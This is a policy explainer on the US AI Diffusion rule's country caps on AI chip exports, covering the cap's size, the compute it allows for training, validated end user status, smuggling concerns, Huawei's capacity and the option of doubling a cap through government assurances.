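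This answers the objection better if many companies could have qualified. An applicant had to meet the strictest level of FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and show how they could check that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

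BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days but set no such target for national status. Brookings pointed out that nobody knew which companies and countries BIS would favour. A company that failed to qualify could still apply for ordinary licences, but its chips would have counted against the cap.

A company might also have needed its government's help. One paragraph of the regulation limits national status to companies whose government has an arrangement with the United States, and lets BIS revoke it if either government ends the arrangement. Elsewhere, BIS wrote only that it "may" seek government assurances before approving an applicant, and CSIS described them as "strongly encouraged". If the stricter paragraph applied, the Ruritanian telecom company could not have escaped the cap just by improving its own security.

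Buyers could also have rented computing power from a validated company's data center, in their own country or abroad. BIS did not restrict renting chips to run models, and it barred validated companies from renting them to Tier 2 customers only for training the most advanced models. Renting might have been cheaper for the Ruritanian hospital group than buying 3,000 H100s. It would have been less useful to a government that wanted its own data center for sensitive records, or to a local cloud company that would be renting from its competitor. Brookings objected that Washington would be letting a small group of favored companies ration computing power in the rest of the world.

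Mid-sized buyers therefore had the most to lose from first-come, first-served allocation. A company that needed 5,000 H100s at once was too large for the low-volume exception but might not have been able to justify the cost of validated status, so it would have depended on there being room under the cap when it applied.

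## Why the caps were set at this size

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained what the country caps were for, but not how it arrived at 790 million TPP. It wanted to limit diversion, meaning the smuggling or resale of chips to China and other embargoed countries. It also wanted to let buyers in Tier 2 countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", while giving those who wanted more chips a reason to seek validated status and accept its security conditions.

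BIS used "the frontier" to mean "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time". It feared that such models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and help attackers break into computer networks. If the largest clusters stayed in trusted hands for a while, governments and developers would have time to study each generation of models and build safeguards before the ability to train them spread. BIS therefore wanted most countries to be somewhat behind the frontier, and the size of the cap determined how far behind they would be.

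### A possible origin for the number

BIS explained how it set the allowances for national validated end users but published no such reasoning for the country cap. For the allowances, it estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, projected how fast such clusters would grow over three years, and set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind that projection.

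The cap is, however, almost exactly half of what one validated company could have had at the end of 2025 (1,582.5 million TPP). Exactly half would be 791.25 million TPP, which is also the total for 50,000 H100s at the rate BIS appears to have used per chip. BIS may have given each country half of one company's allowance. It may also have picked 50,000 because it was a round number that looked generous.

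The cap was large by the standards of January 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND Corporation consultant, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, that the fastest American supercomputer for modeling nuclear weapons had 44,000 processors. Any Tier 2 country could have built a machine of that size under its cap. CSIS compared the cap with the roughly 25,000 A100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The cap allowed twice as many H100s, which are much faster than A100s.

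### What 50,000 H100s could train

A threshold in the Diffusion rule can be used to test the "short of the frontier" aim. BIS restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It wrote that government experts had agreed that models at this level would make it significantly easier to threaten US security. CSIS treats 10^26 as the rule's definition of the frontier and places GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at a tenth of that level.

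A full cap of H100s could reach that threshold in about two months. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

49,900 chips × 989.5 trillion operations per second × 0.4 = 1.975 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.975 × 10^19) = 5.06 million seconds, or about 59 days

At 30% of peak speed the run would take 78 days, and at 50% it would take 47. A GPT-4-class model of 10^25 operations would take about six days. A cap's worth of newer chips would have taken longer, because it has less 16-bit computing power. At 16 bits, the larger run would have taken 88 days on GB300s and 128 days on Rubins.

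A single owner of all the chips allowed under the cap could therefore have trained a model that BIS considered dangerous enough to control, and repeated the run several times a year. BIS set no limit on one buyer's share, so a government could have arranged for a national AI company to apply first. CSIS expected governments to do something like this so that national priorities decided who got chips. It also thought that neighbouring countries might pool their chips. BIS could still have refused a suspicious application.

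The result changes if many buyers share the cap. Ten owners with equal shares would each have about 5,000 H100s and would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. A buyer with one year's worth of chips under the low-volume exception would need almost five years. An owner would need about 29,000 H100s to finish within 100 days, so at most one owner in each country could have done it. The cap would have kept buyers below the threshold if banks, hospitals and telecom companies each bought a few thousand chips, but not if one buyer took most of the cap.

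### A fixed cap and a moving frontier

BIS also described the frontier as constantly advancing. By that standard, a model trained with 10^26 operations is no longer at the frontier once the leading models surpass it. The best available comparison is with the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, which may not convert exactly to TPP. The last three rows are projections.

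| Date | Largest data center (H100-equivalents) | Country cap as a share of it | One national validated end user's allowance as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 50% | none yet |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 25% | 20% |
| June 2025 | 300,000 | 17% | 20% |
| December 2025 | 470,000 | 11% | 21% |
| May 2026 | 760,000 | 7% | 22% |
| July 2026 | 1.1 million | 5% | 20% |
| October 2027 | 2.0 million | 2.5% | 16% |
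| November 2027 | 3.5 million | 1.4% | 9% |

When BIS published the rule, a country's cap allowed half as much computing power as the world's largest data center had. The cap would have fallen to a fifteenth of the largest at the time by May 2026, and to about a seventieth by the end of 2027. Even a country that had filled its cap by then would have had less computing power than the largest data center had in August 2024.

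BIS had foreseen much of this growth. The allowances for validated companies would have stayed at about a fifth of the largest site until mid-2026. At Epoch's growth rate, that is a lag of about 16 months, not far from the 12 months BIS intended.

A flat country cap suited one of BIS's purposes, since the reward for getting validated status would have grown every quarter until early 2027. But it was hard to reconcile with the promise that buyers could develop any model short of the frontier. In early 2025 a country could have used its cap to train models close to the best. By late 2027 the cap would have kept it several generations behind, unless it made up for the lack of chips in other ways. BIS said it fixed the figure for three years to give industry predictability. CSIS recommended revising the thresholds annually to reassure Tier 2 countries that Washington was not deliberately leaving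 them behind.

The size of the largest data center is an imperfect measure of how many chips a developer needs for training, because data center owners use many of their chips to serve customers.

### Training compute as a guide

BIS used the number of operations in a model's training as a proxy for what the model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The proxy has since become less reliable. According to Epoch AI, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, made up 90–99% of training computation when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Developers now make much of their progress in other ways, such as training small models on the output of large ones or teaching models to reason through problems at length.

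In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the count includes the later stages of training and called the news bad for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

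On these figures, a country with a full cap of H100s would have needed less than two months to carry out as many operations as went into most of the 2026 Claude models. Doing so would not have produced an equally good model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which an outside developer would have had to discover or copy. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to try out ideas.

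The findings weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold more than the case for a cap. A threshold covers one training run, whereas a cap on chips also limits how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many people can use the results. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, made a similar argument in January 2025 in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. New reasoning models performed better when given more time on a problem, and developers had spent more than $20,000 on computing for a single puzzle in one well-known test. If such models became common, he argued, a shortage of chips would also limit a country's ability to use AI.

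The delay a cap would have caused is harder to estimate now than it was in 2025. If good algorithms spread quickly through published research and open models, countries can catch up with the previous year's best AI models using fewer chips.

### Would a cap have reduced smuggling?

Heim named two problems with the earlier controls. A buyer in a country without restrictions could import chips and send them on to China, or build a data center in that country and let Chinese companies use it over the internet.

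BIS had little hope of catching this by inspection because it had a small enforcement staff and no list of where the world's AI chips were. Goodrich compared checking data centers under those conditions to looking for a needle in a haystack. CSIS saw the caps as an admission of these limits: if unvetted buyers held fewer chips, smugglers would have less surplus to divert.

There was good evidence that chips were being diverted, but not of how many. BIS had reports of Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries, and Goodrich described a reported case in which Nvidia inspected a data center and found its chips in place, and the owners then packed everything up and shipped it out. He also noted unusual jumps in sales to Southeast Asia in 2023 and 2024, though companies there were building real data centers too. When the historian Chris Miller asked him what share of the chips in Tier 2 countries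 ended up with Chinese users, he said only the suppliers could know. Without that number, nobody outside government could judge whether a cap of 50,000 chips was too high or too low to make a difference.

A cap would have limited how many chips could be lost to smuggling through any one country, but the limit was high. CSIS valued 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, so smuggling within the cap could still have been substantial. The cap also would not have limited small orders. A smuggling ring could have used the low-volume exception through several front companies, though BIS would have had notices of the larger shipments to check.

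Validated status offered stronger protection because validated companies had to account for their chips twice a year and BIS could inspect their sites. Goujon and colleagues saw this oversight as the purpose of the whole design. Restricting sales everywhere and then granting exemptions gave BIS leverage to make data center owners track and report their chips. On that view, the cap only had to be low enough to inconvenience large buyers.

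Renting chips remotely was a bigger gap. Patel said in the ChinaTalk discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and Malaysia was a particular worry because Chinese firms were leasing so much capacity there. Heim acknowledged that the Diffusion rule hardly addressed remote use. A country cap was at best an indirect answer, because it would have reduced the number of chips that unvalidated owners could rent out but not controlled who rented them. BIS did not deal with remote access directly until November 2026, in the same rule that repealed the caps.

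Anthropic, one of the framework's supporters in industry, told the US government that the framework would help keep powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach, and asked for tougher action on smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued in May that the Trump administration should keep some version of the country tiers. It also wanted better terms for India, Israel and Poland, a stronger effort against smuggling, and more use of chips as a bargaining tool.

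### Lost sales and resentment

Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule. Nvidia stood to lose the most, since it sold most of the chips the rule covered. Heim and others expected companies that could not build data centers in Tier 2 countries to build them elsewhere, but Patel doubted that this would save all of Nvidia's sales. Western countries were already short of data centers with enough power, so they would not have had room for all the extra chips.

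Oracle's complaint was only partly about the country caps. A separate limit allowed a company to place no more than 7% of its chips in any one Tier 2 country, and according to CSIS, Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over that limit. Oracle could have stayed under the limit by building much more in Tier 1 countries, at considerable cost.

Supporters of the rule thought companies were exaggerating the harm. Goodrich recalled earlier export controls that firms had called catastrophic before telling their shareholders that the effect would be small or nil, and he had seen no warnings to shareholders about this one. Heim suspected that companies were protesting so loudly partly because the change of administration finally gave them a chance of getting a rule withdrawn. Microsoft, by contrast, had said it was confident it could comply, probably because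 large American cloud companies could expect validated status and would then have faced less competition from local rivals.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main trade group for American chipmakers, told BIS that the caps ignored how fast demand for computing power was growing and that officials had set them without formally consulting industry. It predicted that companies would order more than they needed, partly to keep competitors out.

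The association complained that a licensed replacement for a broken chip could count against the cap, even though the country gained nothing. It also warned that the caps could clash with another BIS rule, issued the same week, that treated many unfinished chips as advanced AI chips unless the maker could show otherwise. Such chips cross several borders before they are complete, and BIS might have counted them each time. Countries with large packaging and testing industries could then have filled their caps without gaining a working data center. The manufacturing exception would have prevented much of this, but it did not cover repair or refurbishment.

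Heim explained that buyers in Tier 2 countries could still get gaming chips freely, because BIS had expanded an existing exception for chips not meant for data centers to cover almost the whole world. This made the association's case weaker when it described the rule as a quota system for consumer products as well as data center chips. Nvidia had given the same warning about gaming chips.

CSIS was more concerned about the political damage. It thought that barring Tier 2 countries from trying to train a leading model would matter to them even though few were likely to succeed. Supporters of the caps took those low odds as evidence that the harm would be small. CSIS expected India, the Gulf states and others to comply in public while reducing their dependence on the United States. They might develop a simpler set of technologies of their own, with specialized chips that were good enough for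 industry even if they could not match Nvidia's.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that this would get far. She compared it with critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about their dependence on China but had done little to end it, because they were unwilling to pay for alternatives. The supply chain for advanced chips is even narrower and would be harder to reproduce. But Egan agreed with the critics about the damage to trust. She said that governments often use their control of a supply chain in private, but the United States had done so in public, which could put countries off American technology in general.

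Both arguments can be right. Resentment might not have produced a rival to Nvidia by 2027, but it could still have made governments less willing to give Washington the help against smuggling that the rule depended on.

### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

If China could have supplied the chips that the United States withheld, the caps would have reduced American companies' sales without holding any country back. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that customers would turn to foreign suppliers, even ones with worse products, and cited the overseas expansion of Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses.

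In early 2025, the evidence suggested that capped countries could not easily turn to Chinese chips instead. CSIS put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's most advanced chip. It cited a forecast that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them much faster. Of about 260 AI models whose hardware was known, two had used Ascend chips. Goodrich said that nobody had found a data center outside China with even 10,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips, and that Huawei was struggling to fill orders at home. Customers would also have had to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Goodrich expected that countries that had trouble getting licences would instead buy Nvidia's H20, which was outside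 the caps and good at running models.

CSIS accepted that China could not make up the shortfall in the short term. It warned that the technology gap might narrow, and that China could meanwhile win users with free AI models that needed fewer chips. Heim agreed that this could change and wanted the government to check at least every year. He thought the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that Huawei would stay weak.

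By November 2026, Huawei could build data centers large enough to have mattered to a capped country. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch projected, Horinger has about 77,000, or one and a half times a country cap.

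Huawei could have undermined the cap in one important country without matching Nvidia, because two thirds of the capacity at Horinger would have been enough to double what a country could get under its cap. Doing the same for ten countries would have taken more than six such sites, at a time when Chinese companies wanted the chips themselves. Horinger is also inside China, so it shows how much Huawei can build, not how much it can spare for export.

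## How a government could double its cap

A government that wanted a higher cap would have had to promise the United States that it would protect the chips. The United States could then have raised the cap by up to 100%, to at most 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. No government secured an increase before the Trump administration abandoned the rule.

### From a promise to a higher cap

To double its cap, a government would first assure the United States that it was committed to protecting advanced chips in a way "consistent with U.S. national security interests". If the US government found the assurances good enough, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would add the country to paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the export regulations. Paragraph (a) of that supplement listed the Tier 1 countries. BIS would still review licence applications as before, but would apply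 the higher cap.

Washington judged a government's assurances and also chose how much to raise its cap. Under the regulation, caps "may be increased up to 100%", so a government could have met every American demand and received an increase of, for example, 25%. BIS published no scale linking stronger assurances to larger increases. Some summaries omitted the "up to". The White House wrote that governments signing an arrangement "can double their chip caps", and Perkins Coie described an increase of 100%.

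The table shows what different increases would have been worth, next to the separate allowance for one national validated end user.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard country cap | 790 | 49,900 | 13,170 |
| Cap raised by 25% | 987.5 | 62,400 | 16,460 |
| Cap raised by 50% | 1,185 | 74,800 | 19,750 |
| Cap raised by 100% | 1,580 | 99,800 | 26,330 |
| One validated company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 26,380 |
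| One validated company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

A higher cap would not have moved a country into Tier 1. The annex was titled "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", but the licence exception of that name covered only the countries in paragraph (a). A company from a paragraph (b) country would still have needed a licence for a large order, and it could not have become a universal validated end user. BIS would also have kept its presumption of denial for exports of the most powerful unpublished model weights to that company.

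The rule did not make clear which cap applied to some cross-border projects. Suppose Ruritania, the invented Tier 2 country, had given assurances, and a company from a neighbouring country that had given none wanted to build a data center there. One clause applied the standard cap to companies based in unlisted countries, while another applied the higher cap to exports to listed countries. Applying the higher cap is the more sensible reading, because BIS counted chips by destination and Ruritania's government would have been the one protecting them.

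### Who could start the process

The State and Commerce departments could open talks with a foreign government on their own initiative. A company could also prompt talks by applying for a licence. If BIS had not yet raised a country's cap, an applicant that wanted more than the cap allowed was to say so in its application and give contact details for the foreign officials Washington should approach.

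In the earlier example, the Ruritanian hospital group applied for 3,000 H100s in April 2027, when Ruritania's cap was nearly full. Its supplier could have asked for an increase and named an official in Ruritania's trade ministry. If Washington had then doubled the cap, BIS could have licensed another 790.8 million TPP, enough to cover the whole order of 47.5 million. But BIS set no deadline for talks between the governments and did not say whether it would hold the application open during them. A buyer that needed its chips within months could hardly have relied on an increase.

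Companies also had little incentive to push for an increase. It would have gone to the country as a whole, and BIS would have licensed the additional chips in the order applications arrived, as under the standard cap. A company might have spent a year persuading two governments to negotiate, only for a competitor to get most of the additional chips. A large company would usually have done better to seek validated status instead.

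### What a government would have had to promise

BIS did not say what assurances would be adequate. The regulation refers only to "government-to-government assurances", and the preamble adds the general aim of protecting chips. The White House described broader arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States, and build "shared values" about the development and use of AI. Because clean energy has little to do with smuggling, its inclusion suggests that the Biden administration wanted to use the caps to bargain over AI policy more generally, including how countries powered their data centers.

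The best precedent was the deal between Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company that gave up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, that committed them to comply with US and international rules on trade and security and to use AI responsibly. Reuters reported the following month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties if G42 broke its promises, and could enforce them through arbitration in London, so Washington would not have had to depend on Emirati courts.

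Despite its name, the agreement was between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft supplied the technology, had a seat on G42's board and could take G42 to arbitration. A government seeking a higher cap would have been making promises about every buyer in its territory, including private companies it did not run. To keep those promises, it would probably have needed export laws that covered AI chips, customs officers who could recognize the chips, and a way to check that they were still in the data centers that had ordered them.

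The conditions for validated companies suggest what else Washington might have wanted. These companies had to report their chips and accept inspections. They also had to give assurances against using chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Buyers with ordinary licences had no such general duties. A government could have filled part of that gap by requiring every large buyer to register its chips, or by letting American officials visit data centers. Either would have helped BIS track where the chips were.

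Several practical matters were also open:

- BIS did not specify whether an assurance had to be a treaty, a memorandum or a letter from a minister.
- It gave no procedure for taking a country off the list if its government broke its word. Chips already in the country would presumably have stayed, and a country above the standard cap would have received no more licences.
- It did not explain whether a higher cap would last beyond 2027, when the caps themselves were due for replacement.

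Leaving the terms open let American negotiators ask different things of Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, where the risks were different. It also meant a government had to start talks without knowing what it would have to agree to or how many chips it would get.

### Assurances and validated companies

A company could not use this provision to double its own allowance. The increase applied to the cap "for a given destination", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allowances for national validated end users in a separate schedule. BIS said in its press release that a company's allowance was "separate from, and not impacted by" the host country's cap. The two limits are easy to confuse because a doubled country cap of 1,580 million TPP is only about 160 H100s below one company's allowance at the end of 2025, 1,582.5 million.

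The regulation is inconsistent on whether a Tier 2 company needed its government's help to get national validated status. The guidelines for validated companies require an arrangement between the company's own government and the United States, but the main section lets BIS decide whether to seek assurances from the government of the country where the company wants to build. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) treats an agreement between the company's government and Washington as a condition of applying.

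The two passages can concern different governments. If the Ruritanian telecom company had wanted to build in a neighbouring country, BIS could have required an arrangement with Ruritania and then decided whether to seek assurances from the neighbour as well, and the passages would be compatible. They conflict in the more common case of a company building at home, where the same government's commitment is optional in one passage and required in the other.

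The stricter passage is hard to dismiss as mere guidance, because the main section requires applicants to follow the guidelines. BIS might still have accepted a modest "arrangement", such as an existing security agreement, and kept the fuller "assurances" for riskier countries, but it never had to decide. A Tier 2 company planning its application in early 2025 would have been wise to assume that it needed an arrangement, so The Diplomat's reading is reasonable, though the text is not conclusive.

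### An empty list

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, paragraph (b) of the annex had a heading but listed no countries. It still listed none in a September 2025 copy on the BIS website. The Commerce Department had announced four months earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so a government no longer had anything to gain from being added.

The empty list is weak evidence about whether governments would have wanted the bargain. They had only four months to negotiate before Washington abandoned the rule, and the talks over G42, a single company, had taken months. No country was close to reaching its cap, and a government could reasonably wait to see what the new administration would do.

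### What governments asked for instead

Governments that complained about the caps in early 2025 mostly wanted to be exempt from them. The European Commission objected the day the White House released the rule. In a joint statement, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that its members should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and planned to do the same with the next one.

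Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1. A German company could have bought chips for Munich without a licence but might have needed one to move them to Warsaw. The assurance provision did not fit the EU well because BIS wrote it for the governments of individual destinations. Each capped member would apparently have had to negotiate for itself, and success would have raised its cap but left the EU split between tiers.

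Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized his country's exclusion from Tier 1 and asked the European Commission for support. Switzerland and Israel also sought better terms, and India held its own talks with Washington. Doubling the cap would have left much of these close partners' complaint unaddressed. Poland, which hosts American troops, would have had to give special assurances to receive a limited number of chips, while Spain and Ireland had no cap. BIS had published its two criteria for Tier 1 but no procedure for countries to apply.

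Reuters reported on 29 April 2025 that the new Trump administration was discussing whether to replace the tiers with a worldwide licensing system based on agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, told Reuters that this was one alternative and that the work was still in progress. Reuters also reported that officials were considering lowering the low-volume exception from about 1,700 H100s to 500, which would have required licences for many more orders.

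Under the Diffusion rule, a country that refused to negotiate would still have had the standard cap of 790 million TPP. Without one, its access would have depended on what its government could offer. That might have suited Poland or the Gulf states better than a small country with little to trade. In May, the US government decided not to enforce the rule, which Morrison Foerster attributes partly to protests from American partners and allies. That same week, Trump announced large AI agreements in the Gulf.

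### Was doubling worth the commitment?

The extra chips were a modest reward for a government with large ambitions. A fully doubled cap had to serve all of a country's ordinary buyers until the end of 2027, yet a single validated company could have held more chips than that by the end of 2025. Doubling the cap would have offset only about seven months of growth in the largest data centers.

Most smaller countries had little reason to negotiate because they were unlikely to fill the standard cap. Doubling the cap would have been most useful to a country with moderate demand, spread across many hospitals, banks and local cloud companies that each wanted a few thousand chips but could not justify the cost of validated status. It could also have suited a government that wanted computers for sensitive work but did not want to give American officials the inventories and customer lists required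 of validated companies, although the US might have asked for similar access as part of the assurances.

The standard cap allowed enough H100s for one owner to train a model with 10^26 operations within 100 days, and a doubled cap allowed enough for three such owners. By doubling a country's cap, the United States would have accepted more possible developers of powerful models in a place where it had not vetted the individual buyers. It would therefore have needed some confidence in the government, which gave it a reason to ask for something in return.

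Signing an arrangement looks much more valuable to the foreign government if its companies could not get validated status without one. Signing would then have let each approved company obtain 320,000 H100-equivalents, and the higher cap would have been a minor benefit. If the rule is read more loosely, so that companies could qualify without an arrangement, a government could have left its largest companies to do so and avoided a commitment on export controls and energy policy.

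Signing also carried a risk. If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke national validated status and, "as appropriate", stop universal validated end users from operating in the country. Those end users were likely to include the big American cloud companies, so a government that signed mainly to double its cap and then fell out with Washington could have lost access to far more computing power than the extra 50,000 H100s had provided.

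## How analysts estimated whether the caps would bind

A country had reason to negotiate for a doubled cap only if it was going to fill the standard one. To predict that in early 2025, analysts had to estimate how many chips the country's buyers would want by the end of 2027, excluding exempt buyers and orders. Companies rarely publish their chip orders, but they do announce data centers, usually with the electrical capacity in megawatts, so most estimates started from those announcements.

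### From planned data centers to chips

A full estimate has six steps:

1. Add up the data-center capacity that companies plan to open in the country from 2025 to 2027.
2. Keep only the part meant for AI chips, since many data centers run ordinary websites and business software.
3. Subtract the capacity where American cloud companies and other validated end users will own the chips.
4. Subtract small orders under the low-volume exception.
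5. Convert the remaining megawatts to TPP.
6. Compare the result with the standard cap of 790 million TPP and the doubled cap of 1,580 million.

The subtraction for validated companies depends on who owns the chips, not the building. In many data centers, known as colocation sites, a landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the tenants install their own computers. If a Brazilian landlord's only tenant had been a validated American cloud company, the tenant's chips would not have counted against Brazil's cap.

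The conversion to TPP depends on the chip. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 6,238 servers needed for a full cap would draw about 64 megawatts. Networking and storage equipment might add a tenth, bringing the total to about 70 megawatts. GB300s come in racks of 72, and a full cap would fill 183 racks. CSIS gives a maximum of 130 kilowatts for a rack of GB200s. If each GB300 rack draws slightly more, at 135 kilowatts, a full cap would draw about 25 megawatts, or 27 with the same allowance for other equipment.

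| Chip | Number under the cap | Power for a full cap (megawatts) | Power for a doubled cap | Power for one national validated company's 2027 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 70 | 140 | 450 |
| GB200 | 19,750 | 36 | 71 | 230 |
| GB300 | 13,170 | 25 | 50 | 160 |

These figures cover computing equipment at full load. Cooling and electrical losses commonly add 20–30% to the power a site draws from the grid, and developers do not always say whether their announced figures include them.

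Later estimates for real chip fleets fall within this range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* put OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a full cap would need 56 megawatts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips drew a little over 10 gigawatts, which works out to about 33 megawatts for a full cap. Both fleets mixed old and new chips.

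The GB300 figure is the better guide for data centers opening in 2026 and 2027, and it makes the cap look much smaller than "50,000 chips" suggests. One gigawatt of GB300s would have filled 40 country caps, compared with 14 for one gigawatt of H100s.

The next table applies the method to a hypothetical country with 500 megawatts of planned capacity. The part of that capacity that serves AI is all for GB300s. The small orders come from four buyers that use the full low-volume exception for three years.

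| | Validated companies own most of the chips | Local companies own most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Part for AI chips | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Owned by validated companies | 250 MW | 100 MW |
| Small orders | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Left to count against the cap | 40 MW | 190 MW |
| In TPP | 1.26 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Result | Over the standard cap, under the doubled cap | Nearly four times the doubled cap |

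### Four analyses from early 2025

SemiAnalysis had the most detailed data, a site-by-site model of current and planned capacity at the world's data centers. Patel and colleagues used it to estimate that AI chip purchases would bring more than 5 gigawatts of computing capacity to Tier 2 countries by 2027. That is enough for about 200 times as many GB300s as one country's cap allowed. They did not think all of this capacity was at risk, and they doubted that the rule would reduce total chip shipments much, because developers could build more in Tier 1 countries and big American cloud companies could take over projects abroad. They expected the rule to hurt mainly landlords with large plans in Tier 2 countries, who might not find tenants with enough chips.

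CSIS used the same SemiAnalysis model to compare countries, so its findings are not independent confirmation. It counted four Tier 2 countries and nine of the 18 favoured allies with more than 1 gigawatt of planned AI capacity. Five of those nine allies had more than 2 gigawatts. Barath Harithas, who wrote the analysis, expected Malaysia to be hit hardest, followed by India, and Brazil to be the most affected country in Latin America.

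One gigawatt is a high threshold for judging whether a cap would bind. A country with 50 megawatts could have powered enough GB300s to reach twice its cap, so more than four countries may have been at risk. However, the count includes capacity for American cloud companies, which would not have counted toward the caps. Harithas considered this when he judged that India's close ties to those companies gave it some protection, but he did not subtract that capacity to get a net figure for each country.

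Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group looked at electricity instead. For each country, they estimated how much generation new power plants had added over the previous five years and subtracted the growth in demand. The United States had added a surplus of 90 terawatt-hours a year, Brazil 34, Germany 30, Poland 14 and the UAE 13. Six of the ten countries with the largest surpluses were in Tier 1, which suggested to them that the favoured countries were also best placed to build quickly.

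The GB300s allowed under one cap would use only about 0.2 terawatt-hours if they ran all year, so even Poland had added enough surplus electricity to run dozens of times that many. The measure shows where power was available but is a poor guide to demand for chips. India had no surplus, though companies were planning some of the largest sites there.

Lennart Heim's paper for the RAND Corporation focused more on the rule's design than on national forecasts. Its introduction, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, describes how the framework used computing power as leverage and positioned providers from Tier 1 countries to lead worldwide. If he was right about those providers, much of the planned capacity in Tier 2 would have fallen outside the caps.

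The analyses disagreed about which countries had most to lose. Goujon and colleagues thought the conditions seemed aimed especially at the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because both had recently announced ambitious plans for AI infrastructure. In April 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) likewise recommended keeping cap-like limits for those two countries while letting small quantities of chips flow easily. CSIS put Malaysia and India first because it relied on capacity due by 2027, and the Gulf's confirmed projects were still small. The answer depends on whether one gives more weight to construction plans or to governments' ambitions and money.

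### Gross plans and net demand

Patel and colleagues divided overseas data centers by the kind of demand they served, which affected whether their chips would have counted toward the caps. Chips for sovereign AI projects, in which a local company sells subsidized computing power to universities, hospitals, the military or start-ups, would usually have counted. But Patel and colleagues considered this market too small to matter globally, despite its publicity. Chips in data centers for American cloud companies would mostly not have counted.

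The other two kinds were harder to classify. Some developers proposed enormous sites abroad because the United States was running short of power, and the effect of these sites on the cap would have depended on the tenants they found. Large cloud companies from outside the United States could have used up a cap unless they had validated status. Capacity planned for a Chinese-owned company might have stood empty because of the controls on China rather than the country cap.

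The total could change considerably depending on who owned the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. If they had owned the same share of the 5 gigawatts in Tier 2, other owners would have had about 1.5 gigawatts, still enough to power as many GB300s as 60 country caps would allow. Other owners probably had more than that, because American companies keep most of their chips in the United States.

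Analysts also had to guess which local companies would get validated status, because BIS had approved none under the new rule when these analyses appeared. Their estimate for a country could range from almost no chips counting against its cap, if every large applicant succeeded, to a total far over the cap, if all of them failed.

Data center owners would also have reacted to the rule. CSIS described a landlord who had borrowed heavily to build for the newest chips and was waiting for a local tenant to get approval for them. Loan payments would fall due while the racks were empty, and filling them with older chips would waste the expensive cooling and power equipment. The landlord would probably lease to an American cloud company that could install chips at once. The cap would then have bound the local tenant, though the country might have ended up with just as many chips.

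### Why announced capacity is too high

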